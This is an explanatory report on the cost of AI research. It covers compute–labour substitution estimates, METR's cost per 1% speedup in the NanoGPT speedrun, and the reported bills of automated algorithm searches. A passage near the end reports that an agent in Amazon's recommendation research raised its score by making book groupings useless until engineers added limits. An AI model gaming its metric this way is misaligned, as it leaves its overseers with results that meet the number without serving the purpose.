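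Developers test most ideas on small models. They train several sizes with and without a change, plot loss against compute, and extend both curves to the scale they care about. They then test promising changes in larger trials, often called derisking runs, before adding them to a final training run.

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas using 10²² operations each, then retests the best ten using 10²⁴ operations each. The first round costs $2.2 million and the second costs $22 million. An agent that proposed ideas for free would not reduce either cost, but one that could predict which five of the ten were worth retesting would save $11 million.

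Small trials can mislead in both directions. A change may help a small model and do nothing for a large one, so the laboratory pays for a larger trial that fails. A laboratory may also reject an idea that would have helped a large model. This error may cost more, because the laboratory never finds out what it would have saved. The Transformer's advantage over older networks, for example, grew with the size of the run. Better extrapolation from small trials would make experiments cheaper even if chip prices stayed the same. If trials at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a laboratory could run 1,000 of them with the compute for one full-sized run.

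### Whether labour can replace experiments

Labour can replace some compute, for example through better judgement about which experiments to run. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. Labour and compute are good substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. If σ is zero, a laboratory needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs cars and drivers.

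Earlier discussions of AI research relied mainly on an estimate of σ for manufacturing plants. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu instead used data from OpenAI (2016 to 2024), DeepMind (from 2014), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023). They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from chip rental rates. They had no direct record of research compute, so they estimated it for every company and year by multiplying training compute by the ratio of research to training compute reported for OpenAI in 2024.

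The baseline model treats a unit of compute as equally useful for research in any year. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ) is 2.58, so a 10% rise in wages relative to compute prices goes with about 28% more compute per worker.

The second model counts experiments near the size of the largest current models. These experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than compute prices fell. If people could have replaced the experiments, the companies should have shifted spending towards staff. They spent relatively more on compute instead, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is not statistically different from zero.

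The 95% intervals, which allow for guesswork in the data, are roughly 1.2 to 3.9 for the first model and −0.7 to 0.5 for the second. They don't overlap, so the disagreement comes from the choice of model rather than from noise in the data.

Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second model. They reason that if the baseline were right, accounting for the size of frontier models shouldn't have changed the estimate so much. But the second model depends more heavily on the assumption that the ratio of research to training compute is fixed. That assumption implies that each company can run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year, and the result could be badly wrong if the true number changed. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that the ratio does vary, at least between companies.

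The value of σ matters a great deal once automated labour becomes cheap. The table describes a hypothetical laboratory that initially spends 70% of its research budget on experiments and 30% on labour, close to Z.ai's proportions. The middle column shows the gain in research effort from 100 times as much labour with the same compute. The last column shows the cost of the original amount of effort if labour becomes 100 times cheaper and the laboratory adjusts its mix of labour and compute.

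| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Cost of the same effort with labour 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 53% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 2.58 | 17 | 2% |

Nearly free labour would almost eliminate the cost of a doubling under the baseline, but would cut it by at most 30% under the second model, where any further saving has to come from cheaper experiments. Both calculations extend the estimates far beyond the price changes in the data, so the extreme results are less certain than the direction of the effect.

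The estimates also treat all labour as identical. A hundred ordinary researchers may have to run an experiment that one exceptional researcher would know to skip. AI systems that are faster or more capable than people might therefore save more compute than the historical data suggest.

### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

According to the bottleneck argument, automated research would stall if the stock of chips were fixed. As AI systems improve, the laboratory can run more copies of them as researchers, but if σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments limits what the extra copies can add. Research effort then levels off, and growth accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that each doubling is easier to find than the last. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers.

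Tom Davidson of Forethought replied that better algorithms increase the supply of experiments too. If training takes half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. If running a model also takes half the compute, they can support twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs double, so neither holds the other back, whatever the value of σ. Research effort on fixed chips is then proportional to efficiency, *A*, and the research equation becomes

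growth rate of A = constant × A × A^(−β) = constant × A^(1−β).

Growth accelerates if β is below 1, or equivalently if *r* is above 1. Complementarity alone no longer prevents this, so the outcome again depends on the value of *r*, which is disputed.

The reply assumes that the same improvements make both experiments and AI researchers cheaper. Experiments mostly involve training, while AI researchers use inference, and the efficiency of training and inference may improve at different rates. If labour and experiments are complements, the slower rate limits overall progress. Davidson agreed that he had no particular reason to expect equal rates, but thought the argument would still hold if returns were high enough for both.

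Whitfill and Wu accepted the point for their baseline model but not for the one based on frontier-sized experiments. A better algorithm makes a large run produce a more capable model, but the run still occupies the same chips for the same time, so the number of such experiments doesn't change. A laboratory could run more experiments by holding its target capability fixed and using each efficiency gain to shrink them, but it would give up the more capable models that the same gains could have produced.

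## What human improvements cost in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun has a single goal, whereas laboratory budgets cover many kinds of research. Speedrun contestants publish the code and running time of every record, and METR used these records to estimate how many hours of work went into each 1% cut in training time.

### Rules and history

Contestants compete to train a language model of about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which took 45 minutes.

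*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lets contestants change almost anything except the stream of training text. In January 2025, one contestant beat the existing record by splitting the text into different units, but the result didn't count because it broke this rule. Results vary from run to run, so contestants have to repeat a run enough times to show, at p < 0.01, that the average loss meets the target.

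Jordan later banned a compiler setting that made each run about 3 seconds faster but required 25 minutes of untimed preparation. Some preparation is still untimed, so the record time understates the total time needed to train the model.

Chips of the same type can differ slightly in speed, so a contestant runs the old and new code on the same machine and subtracts the time saved from the official record. In an example from METR, the old code took 86.74 seconds and the new code took 86.22, which lowered the record from 86.10 seconds to 85.58.

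The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 3 minutes in January 2025, then barely changed until July. Over the next three months it fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, whose author found most of these improvements. By April 2026, the 82nd record was about 82 seconds, 33 times faster than in May 2024.

### Large and small ideas

The third record, in October 2024, introduced an optimiser called Muon and cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. An optimiser's updates to a matrix of parameters are usually strong in a few directions and weak in the rest, and Muon makes them about equally strong in all directions. An exact calculation would take too long, so Muon scales the matrix down and applies a short series of matrix multiplications five times. Each pass changes the strength *s* of a direction to

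3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵,

which quickly brings strengths into a range from about 0.68 to 1.13. With Muon, training needed about a third less text than with Adam, the standard optimiser, and the extra arithmetic added less than 2% to the running time. Two later records improved Muon itself. Together, the three records made training 1.6 times as fast.

Nobody recorded how many hours Muon took to develop. The previous record was four months old, and Jordan had worked out many of the details in an earlier speedrun on image recognition. The fast approximation came from a draft paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who were studying an older optimiser called Shampoo. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large language models, have since adopted Muon.

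Braden Koszarsky set record 18 in January 2025 by lowering one number, the limit used in logit softcapping, from 30 to 15. Softcapping, which the speedrun borrowed from Google's Gemma 2, limits the scores a model can give to possible next words. The change cut training time by 4.8%, from 3.57 to 3.4 minutes. METR later used a scale of effort that assigns about half an hour to changing a single number. By that estimate, each 1% reduction in training time took about six minutes of work, but this ignores all the other numbers that contestants may have changed without success. Jordan doubts that softcapping will help much larger models.

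METR used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to classify the 77 records up to March 2026, by which time training was 31 times as fast. Imported ideas, which contestants took directly from a paper or software library, made training 6.7 times as fast. Adapted ideas, which needed significant changes, made it 3.0 times as fast, and ideas invented in the speedrun made it 1.6 times as fast. These factors multiply to about 32, and imported ideas account for more than half of the doublings in speed.

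Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records were inventions. Muon's first record made training 1.26 times faster, and the other inventions combined gave a further speedup of about 1.27 times. These later inventions account for about a third of the progress since January 2025, so on average each saved about as much time as any other later record.

Most of the speedup didn't require deep ideas. METR rated each record by how obvious its idea was, and the records rated shallow or moderate together made training 21 times faster. Record 12, for example, cut the time by 30%, mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool. FlexAttention's developers had done the difficult work, and their hours don't appear in the speedrun's history.

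### From interviews to a cost per 1%

For its July 2026 cost estimate, METR interviewed two contestants who held 25 records between them and asked about six of those records in detail.

| Record | Cut in training time | Hours (contestant's range) | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 (20–35) | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 (12–24) | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 (3–8) | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 (30–60) | 20 |
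| 53 | 2.4% | 28 (20–40) | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 (20–40) | 9 |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 (105–207) | 14 |

Contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed. For record 58, a contestant spent about three days of a Christmas break trying about 30 ideas, one of which worked. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* likewise recommends having 20 bad ideas to get one good one, and testing them quickly instead of trying to predict which will work.

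For the other records, METR gave a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, each record's code changes, discussions and timing logs. METR asked the model to estimate how long a single experienced engineer, starting from the previous record, would have needed for the research, coding and experiments, and warned it that a short code change can follow a long search. The model's estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1%.

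For the six records in the table, the model's estimates came to about 90 hours. METR therefore multiplied all of its estimates by a correction factor of

142 / 90 ≈ 1.58,

which raises the 10 hours per 1% to about 16. At $150 an hour, roughly the salary of a junior AI researcher on $300,000 a year, each 1% costs $2,400. METR rounds this to $2,500.

METR estimated the uncertainty in the correction factor by repeatedly drawing six records at random, with replacement, from the original six. The 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which corresponds to 11 to 26 hours, or about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%.

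The corrected estimates for all the records add up to about 1,650 hours, or $250,000. METR estimates a cost of around $50,000 up to record 19, where progress became much more expensive. The table shows the total split at record 19, with the gains compounded.

| | Records 2–19 | Records 20–82 |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 45 to 3.1 minutes | 3.1 to 1.4 minutes |
| Estimated labour | 330 hours | 1,320 hours |
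| Hours per record | 18 | 21 |
| Average cut per record | 14% | 1.3% |
| Cost per 1% | about $190 | about $2,400 |

These costs agree with METR's own figures of about $200 and $2,500. The hours per record hardly changed, but an average early record saved about ten times as much as a later one.

Early contestants mostly applied techniques that other researchers had already developed. In the model's estimates, an imported idea takes about 2 hours per 1% improvement, and an invented one takes roughly eight times as long. The $200 is therefore the cost of bringing known methods into a new program, and is a poor guide to the cost of discovering them.

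### What the estimate leaves out

METR scaled the model's estimates to match the interviews, so the similarity of the 14- and 16-hour figures doesn't confirm either one. The model's estimates suggest that the other records took about as much work as the six covered by the interviews, but they agree only weakly with what the contestants reported. For record 46, the contestant reported 40 hours, much of it spent reading about the best number of training examples to use per step. The model estimated about 7 hours, based on a fairly small change to the code.

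The interviews also give little support to the eightfold gap between imported and invented ideas. Records 38, 43 and 46 drew on published work and took about 17 hours per 1%, compared with 13 for the other three. Record 38 took the most hours per 1%, although METR's classification lists it as imported. Six records are too few to settle the question, but they suggest a borrowed idea can need a lot of tuning.

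One contestant also estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about and discussing ideas, time that METR did not count. That is nearly a third of METR's total for all 38 contestants. Spread over his 18 records, it adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contestants reported working directly on a record. Adding 28 hours to each of the six records would more than double the labor cost to $4,700, or 32 hours of work, per 1%. The size of this correction is uncertain because METR elsewhere describes one contestant's background thinking as taking "several days across a year", which would add only a few hours per record.

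The estimate also excludes people who tried to set a record and failed. METR notes that ten contestants produced 90% of the total speedup, which makes a large group of unseen contributors less likely. But even a successful attempt may take more work than is apparent from the finished code.

*modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three Yale students tested a couple of dozen ideas to cut the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds. The final change took about 15 lines of code. The model's attention layers combine information from different words, and the change lets the model remove from their output some information about the current word that it already has elsewhere. Removing this information at full strength left the loss just above the target. The students then let training set the strength separately in 36 places, which lowered the loss enough to drop 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps.

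At 16 hours per 1%, the students' 0.7% gain would have taken about 12 hours, or half an hour for each idea they tried. They don't report their hours, but 12 looks too low even for one person, because they wrote code for each idea, fixed bugs in several, and ran most of them eight times.

Compute is a much smaller omission. Both contestants told METR they had spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on it across all their records, which comes to $150 to $200 per 1% if the six records are typical. Eight runs of 80 seconds use 1.4 chip-hours, or about $3 at $2 per chip-hour, plus preparation. One contestant said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." At MiniMax and Z.ai, by contrast, research compute cost far more than staff, so the speedrun's labour cost isn't a good guide to the full cost of frontier research.

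The wage is also hypothetical, because contestants mostly worked for nothing. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* was written by a contestant who had a job outside AI and had studied language models for only six months. A laboratory would have to pay for such work, and a new hire might be slower than people who chose this contest because they enjoyed it and were good at it. One contestant spent about 70 hours on his first record, mostly learning how the program and the submission process worked, and about 10 minutes on his last.

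| Estimate | Hours per 1% | Cost per 1% at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, uncorrected | 10 | $1,500 |
| Six records from interviews | 14 (11–21) | $2,200 ($1,600–$3,200) |
| Language model, corrected | 16 (11–26) | $2,400 ($1,600–$3,900) |
| Interviews, plus 28 hours per record | 32 | $4,700 |

Most of the omissions lower the estimate, so $2,500 is more likely too low than too high. METR also tests its conclusions about AI agents with costs of $1,000 and $10,000 per 1%, a range that covers every row of the table.

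### Whether the cost has risen

METR found that the cost per 1% stayed roughly constant from record 19 onwards, while training became a little more than twice as fast. A constant cost means that β, which measures how fast costs rise in the research equation, is close to zero. METR had expected costs to rise and doubts that they would stay constant over a wider range.

If they do, halving the training time again will take 69 cuts of 1% at 16 hours each, or about 1,100 hours and $170,000. With a β of 1, it would take about 1,600 hours and $240,000. The difference is modest for one halving, but with a β of 1 the next halving would cost twice as much.

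The data are too noisy to distinguish these cases over a single doubling of speed. Even with a β of 1, the hours needed per 1% would only have doubled over the whole period, while they differ by a factor of 14 across the six records from the interviews. The three earlier records took 20 hours per 1% on average and the three later ones took 13, which, taken literally, would make β negative.

The evidence for a constant cost therefore comes mainly from the language model's estimates, which barely correlate with a record's position in the sequence or the time it saved. METR points out that the estimates vary by about 8 hours around their average of 13, so the model didn't give every record the same number. But random errors would also vary and produce the same flat trend. If the estimates don't distinguish the records that took more work, the cost looks constant mostly because the average record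 kept saving about the same percentage.

Contestants told METR that they had not become faster at finding records with experience. Their tools and intuition had improved, but good ideas had become scarcer, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This supports a constant cost per record but also suggests that the problem was getting harder. A contestant with the skills and tools of early 2025 might have needed more hours for each later gain. If so, β is above zero for research effort of a given quality.

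The Yale students found a similar pattern. Most of their attempts to replace existing parts of the program failed because earlier contestants had tuned those parts for months. Their successful change added something new, so it didn't have to outperform a part that was already tuned. Costs may stay flat as long as contestants keep finding useful additions.

METR's method also can't measure effort during a period without records. The record time stayed near 3 minutes for about half a year in 2025. If few people were working on the problem then, we can't infer anything about its difficulty from the pause. But if many people tried and failed, they put in a lot of work, and METR's curve shows almost none of it because METR assigns hours only to records.

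The starting point matters too. Contestants spent about $50,000 on the first 14-fold speedup and about $200,000 on the next 2.3-fold speedup. Fitting the research equation to these two totals gives a β of about 1.9, which means each doubling costs 3.7 times as much as the last. This β is probably too high, because the early costs leave out the research behind the techniques that contestants borrowed. It also implies that the cost per 1% rose almost fivefold between records 19 and 82, but METR found no such rise. A shift from borrowing known techniques to finding new ones fits the history better than a smooth increase in difficulty.

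By June 2026, the record had fallen to 79.7 seconds, and Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported a time of 77.5 seconds from an automated system. The human cost curve will be hard to extend if more records come from such systems. METR's total already includes estimated human hours for four records that AI systems helped to set, such as the 1.6-second cut in *Aster* (2026).

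## Reported costs of automated search

Developers used automated search to improve algorithms before language models could write useful code, and they have often published what it cost. Most of these figures come from projects that succeeded. Some cover only model usage or only processor time, and few include the developers' own hours.

### Neural architecture search

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google searched for network designs by training one network to write descriptions of others. When a described network classified small images accurately, reinforcement learning made similar descriptions more likely. The search trained 12,800 networks on 800 graphics processors over 28 days, or 22,400 processor-days. Even at 50 cents per processor-hour, the search would have cost about $270,000.

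Much of this work was repetitive, because every network started from random weights and the search discarded the weights afterwards. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018), Hieu Pham and colleagues avoided the repetition by treating all candidates as parts of one large network, so candidates with the same component share its trained weights. Their search took less than 16 hours on one processor, and they reported a roughly 1,000-fold saving. However, a network's score with shared weights only roughly predicts how well it would perform if trained on its own.

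Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar then tested how much the search procedure contributed. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), they picked designs at random from the same set, still with shared weights. Random picking did at least as well as the method of Pham and colleagues on standard image and text tests. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the set of designs, which people had chosen. The processor-days don't include their work.

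Estimates of a search's cost can also be badly wrong. Google's Evolved Transformer (2019) came from an evolutionary search for a better Transformer. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search would cost $940,000 to $3.2 million on rented graphics processors, or $44,000 to $147,000 on Google's own chips. David Patterson and colleagues replied in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that the corresponding estimate of carbon emissions was 88 times too high. Assumptions about chips and data centres accounted for a factor of almost 5. The remaining factor of about 19 arose because Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search trained full-sized networks, when it had trained much smaller ones. Correcting the network size also lowers the cost range for Google's chips to about $2,300 to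 $7,700, less than a hundredth of the lowest estimate for graphics processors.

### How a language model searches

In older architecture searches, people fixed the set of possible designs in advance, according to Safdar and Saadeldin's *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026). A language model can change any part of a program, but it still needs some preparation. For AlphaEvolve, a programmer supplies instructions, a working program to start from and an evaluator, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). A language model then repeatedly changes a stored program, the evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the system stores or discards it.

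Systems differ mainly in which programs they store. The simplest rule is to keep only the best program so far. Safdar and Saadeldin note that this turns the search into hill climbing, since the agent has to abandon any idea that doesn't help immediately. AlphaEvolve keeps a more varied collection, for example good programs of different lengths and complexity, so that a later change can build on a program that is not yet the best.

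The cost of each success follows from the cost of an attempt:

cost per change kept = (model usage per attempt + test cost per attempt) / share of attempts kept.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project of March 2026 is a typical example. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that his agent tried about 700 changes to a small language model's training program in two days and kept about 20. Each test took around five minutes on one H100 chip, which costs 17 cents at $2 an hour. With one success in 35 attempts, chip time cost about $6 per change kept and $120 for the whole search. The changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%, so each 1% reduction cost about $11 in chip time. These figures exclude model usage, whose cost is unknown.

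That is a very low price, but Karpathy's program probably had easier improvements left to find. He had tuned it himself, whereas dozens of contestants had tuned the one in the NanoGPT speedrun. Most of the changes that worked were adjustments to existing settings. Some were new random seeds, whose gains are more likely to come from luck than from a better algorithm.

### Problems with cheap tests

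Searches cost least when a simulator can score each program. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on several problems in computer systems research. Most searches took a few hours and cost between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars. One search found a way to redistribute the parts of a mixture-of-experts model across processors in a fifth of the time the best known procedure takes. Another produced a schedule for cheap, interruptible cloud machines that saved 49% more than an expert's version.

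Cheng and colleagues consider these results a lower bound, because different students ran the searches without much tuning. But they chose a field where programs are easy to check, so the costs are probably lower than in most other research.

Cheaper language models can reduce the bill further. Tanveer's *LEVI* describes a system that gives most of the work to small models and occasionally calls on a large one to suggest a different approach. Tanveer reports that LEVI cost $4.50 each for most of the seven problems in a systems benchmark and $13 for one, compared with $15 to $30 per problem for rival systems. It also had the highest average score, 76.5 against 71.9 for the next best. Small models write broken code more often, but another attempt costs very little. Tanveer expects the advantage to shrink when a test takes an hour, because each failure then wastes far more than the price of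 the model's answer.

In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used search to improve how a language model uses computation on a hard question. A common method is to have the model write 64 solutions and take a majority vote. Their system, AutoTTS, instead searches for a program that controls when to start another solution, continue one, drop one or stop. An AI agent rewrote this program over five rounds, which took 160 minutes and cost $39.87. On mathematics problems not used in the search, the final program used 69.5% fewer tokens (pieces of text) than the 64-solution vote, at about the same average accuracy.

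AutoTTS saves less when compared with a better hand-designed method, which samples solutions one at a time and stops once enough of them agree. Averaged over the same four models and two sets of problems, that method used about 507,000 tokens per problem and AutoTTS used 331,000, a reduction of 35%. This lowers the efficiency factor from 3.3 to 1.5. On one of the four models, the hand-designed method was slightly more accurate and used slightly fewer tokens.

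The $39.87 also excludes the cost of some preparation. To make tests cheap, Zheng and colleagues had the models write 128 solutions to each problem in advance, which every candidate program then reused. From the token counts they report, the 30 problems used in the search must have required about 230 million tokens across the four models. At an illustrative price of 20 cents per million tokens, these would cost $46, more than the search. At that token price, a user would recover the $39.87 after about 270 questions compared with the 64-vote method, and after about 1,100 compared with the better one.

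Sakana AI's announcement of *ShinkaEvolve* gives the number of attempts instead of a price. The system needed 150 attempts to beat AlphaEvolve's solution to a problem about packing 26 circles, where earlier systems often needed thousands. It also found a new way to balance the load in mixture-of-experts models after 30 rounds. The second search may well have been more expensive, because testing a training method means training a model. Counts of attempts are useful for comparing systems on the same problem, but they are of little use for comparing costs across problems.

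Automated search has also been applied to satisfiability solvers, for which the cost of human progress was hard to estimate. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) searched for a better solver of an unusual kind, which simulates a physical system that comes to rest when it has found a solution. The archive from their search holds 414 designs. The table compares one of the best with the original solver, whose settings they had also tuned.

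| Variables in the problem | Median steps, tuned original | Median steps, new design | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 655,000 | 35,000 | 19-fold |
| 1,810 | 3.1 million | 125,000 | 25-fold |
| 2,560 | over 25 million | 655,000 | over 38-fold |

The advantage grows with the size of the problem, but it is measured in steps rather than seconds, and the comparison is with an earlier solver of the same kind rather than the winners of solver competitions. Zhang and colleagues also mention SATLUTION, another system that evolves programs with language models. For integer programming, *Budget-Efficient Automatic Algorithm Design via Code Graph* (Bouscary, Wu and Amin, 2026) mentions EvoCut, which writes extra constraints that help a solver rule out bad answers. Neither paper gives a cost for the system it mentions, so the cost of automated search in these older fields is much less clear than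 in machine learning.

### Searches that train models

Costs rise quickly when each test is a training run. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents make 1,197 attempts to improve three training programs. The agents kept 45 changes, or 3.8%, close to the 3% kept in Karpathy's project. Of the rest, 592 ran properly but didn't help, and 560, nearly half of all attempts, crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy.

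One program trains an image classifier to 96% accuracy, and 97 attempts to improve it cut its running time by 4.6%. Another trains a small language model for a fixed time, and the model's benchmark score rose by 39%. The longest search was on Parameter Golf, a contest to build the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes. Each attempt could use eight H100 chips for ten minutes, which costs about $2.70 at $2 per chip-hour.

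The agents reduced the model's loss by 0.73% in the first 200 attempts and by only 0.81% after 900. The first 200 cost up to $530 in chip time, and the other 700 cost up to $1,900 for a further 0.08%. The marginal cost therefore rose from about $730 to more than $20,000 for each 1% of loss. (A 1% cut in loss is a much larger improvement than a 1% cut in training time, so these prices aren't comparable with those for the speedrun.)

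Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most complete costs, in *Athanor*. They gave four AI agents the task of turning Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model that had only been pre-trained, into a capable assistant. The agents had 32 chips and 104 hours. The chips cost about $10,800, at $3.49 per chip per hour, and the agents' own model usage cost $1,074, for a total of about $11,800. The agents spent less than 4% of their time reasoning and 87% waiting for jobs to finish.

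The agents' best model scored 67.3 on six kinds of task, compared with 66.5 for the assistant that Qwen's developer had made from the same base model. On a second set of tasks, which the agents never saw, the scores were 48.2 and 47.9. These differences are too small to say which model is better. In an earlier measurement, the agents' model would have trailed by about four points without the tasks that involve acting over several steps.

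Here too, the last gains cost the most.

| Score during the search | Total spent by then | Cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 50 | $1,100 | $32 |
| 50 to 60 | $2,400 | $130 |
| 60 to 66 | $10,300 | $1,300 |

The first row also overstates what the agents achieved, because the starter code Zhou and colleagues provided reaches 36 without any research. Athanor measures a gain in capability, so its cost can't be converted into a price per doubling of efficiency.

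A large budget doesn't guarantee a large gain. Safdar and Saadeldin had one agent redesign an unusual image-recognition network over ten weeks. The search used about 2,400 processor-hours, which would cost about $4,800 at $2 an hour. One early idea produced about 80% of the improvement on a small image test, and the final design still performed worse than the best networks on ImageNet.

### Comparisons between automated methods

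These reports show that search can find improvements, but they don't show whether a simpler method would have found them for the same money. Ning and colleagues tested this on Parameter Golf by giving four versions of their system 200 attempts each.

| Version | Reduction in loss | Changes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents with different specialities | 0.73% | 16 |
| Ten agents with the same instructions | 0.60% | 10 |
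| One agent | 0.52% | 14 |
| Agents without the record of earlier attempts | 0.33% | 3 |

The last version is the closest to simple sampling, since its agents could not learn from the record of what had already worked. It still achieved almost half of the full system's gain, so the model's prior knowledge accounts for a good part of the result, and feedback from experiments for most of the rest. Dividing the work among specialists adds less and mainly saves time, because ten agents made about 18 attempts an hour, compared with about two for one agent.

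Ning and colleagues ran each version only once, so chance could explain the smaller differences. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, two searches had identical settings, but one produced solvers that could handle problems with 2,560 variables, while the other got no further than 640.

Tanveer ran three searches per system, all with the same small model and 750 successful tests. On a problem about scheduling database transactions, LEVI scored 64.9, OpenEvolve 59.9 and a third system, GEPA, 54.4. On a scheduling problem for cloud machines, LEVI and OpenEvolve scored less than two points apart, but LEVI came close to its best score after about 50 tests, while OpenEvolve needed more than 600 to approach the same level. Counting only successful tests favours systems that fail often, and OpenEvolve failed often with the small model, so its true cost was probably higher than this comparison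 suggests.

A fixed budget also has to cover both the length and the number of searches. Bouscary and colleagues describe the choice with the formula

expected best score = μ(ω) + Q(B/ω),

where *B* is the total budget and ω is the budget for one search. The term μ(ω) is the average score of a single search, which rises with its budget. *Q* is the extra score from picking the best of several searches, which rises with their number.

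Suppose a laboratory has $100 to spend on searches. A $1 search scores 50 on average, a $10 search scores 60, and a $100 search scores 64. If scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 5, the best of a hundred $1 searches should score about 62.5, the best of ten $10 searches about 67.7, and the single $100 search 64. Bouscary and colleagues prove that, once the budget is large enough, dividing it among several searches of moderate length is better than sampling thousands of programs without feedback or spending it all on one long search. The proof relies on assumptions about how quickly the gains from longer searches and from more searches flatten out.

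Their own system costs less to run because it requests small corrections to a program instead of a whole new program, and tests the corrections in many combinations. On three optimisation problems, it beat searches that rewrite the whole program with the same number of tokens. They also found that giving the model more information about earlier attempts helped on unfamiliar problems but could worsen results on familiar ones.

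The comparison with classical parameter tuning is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues tuned their original solver with a standard optimisation program, and it still needed more than 38 times as many steps on the largest problems as the solver found by the search. Better settings alone therefore don't explain the gain. But the comparison wasn't equal, because the search could explore hundreds of designs and the tuning only one. A fair test would give the tuning program as many solver runs as the whole search used.

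AlphaEvolve is difficult to include in any such test because it is closed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares a newer system with two open-source ones under matched budgets, but has to use published scores for AlphaEvolve. Prices can also differ enormously between systems with similar results. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three ordinary coding agents wrote 117 research papers at about $9 per paper. The reported cost of FARS, a specialised system, was $1,040 per paper, yet one of the three agents scored higher than FARS and another scored almost the same.

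### Costs that the reports leave out

The table lists what each bill covers. Where developers gave only chip time, the cost assumes $2 per chip-hour.

| Search | Cost | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTTS (Zheng and colleagues) | $40 | Five rounds of search | Solutions written in advance |
| Autoresearch (Cunningham and Shetty) | about $120 | Chip time | Model usage |
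| Parameter Golf (Ning and colleagues) | up to $2,400 | Chip time for 900 attempts | Model usage, control runs |
| Image network (Safdar and Saadeldin) | about $4,800 | Chip time | Model usage, human interventions |
| Athanor (Zhou and colleagues) | $11,800 | Chip time and model usage | Earlier searches, building the system |

Most of these reported costs include failed attempts within a successful search but leave out searches that failed entirely. Zhou and colleagues ran earlier searches and used each one to improve the agents' tools for the next, so the $11,800 is the cost of repeating a search with a system that already works. Developers are also less likely to write about a search that found nothing, so the published average looks better than what a new user should expect.

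Part of the research behind a result may have no price. The four Athanor agents relied on public collections of worked solutions, many of which came from stronger language models that someone else had paid to train and run. Every stage of their final recipe was a known method. Uncounted upstream research also makes borrowed speedrun records look cheap.

Human set-up is probably the largest cost missing from the reported figures for the cheapest searches. Cheng and colleagues asked 31 doctoral students how they divide their time on a systems project. Designing the algorithm took 21.5% of it and evaluation took 20.1%. The rest went to tasks that the automated search doesn't do, such as defining the problem, building a simulator and writing the paper. Even if the search did all the design and evaluation, almost six weeks of work would remain in a ten-week project. At $150 an hour, that work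 would cost about $35,000, compared with perhaps $20 for the search. People would have to do most of it in any case, so it matters more for the total cost of research than for the choice between human researchers and automated search.

Automated search creates some new work for people. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of automated research on Amazon's book recommendations. In one run, an agent raised its score by sorting books into ever smaller groups until they were useless for browsing, and engineers had to add limits. In another, eleven experiments in a row failed because the evaluator timed out, and the failures continued until a person stepped in. Safdar and Saadeldin list nine interventions over their ten weeks, including the original brief, a request for bolder ideas and the decision to stop.

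Failures also become more costly as experiments get longer. Chandran and colleagues at Amazon ran one search with experiments of 6 to 52 minutes on a single processor and another with experiments of 9 to 19 hours on several. An experiment in the second search cost about 760 times as much, and 18% of those experiments failed for technical reasons. They therefore added a second agent to check the code before each long experiment. For the short experiments, it was cheaper to let bad code fail and undo the change than to check the code first.

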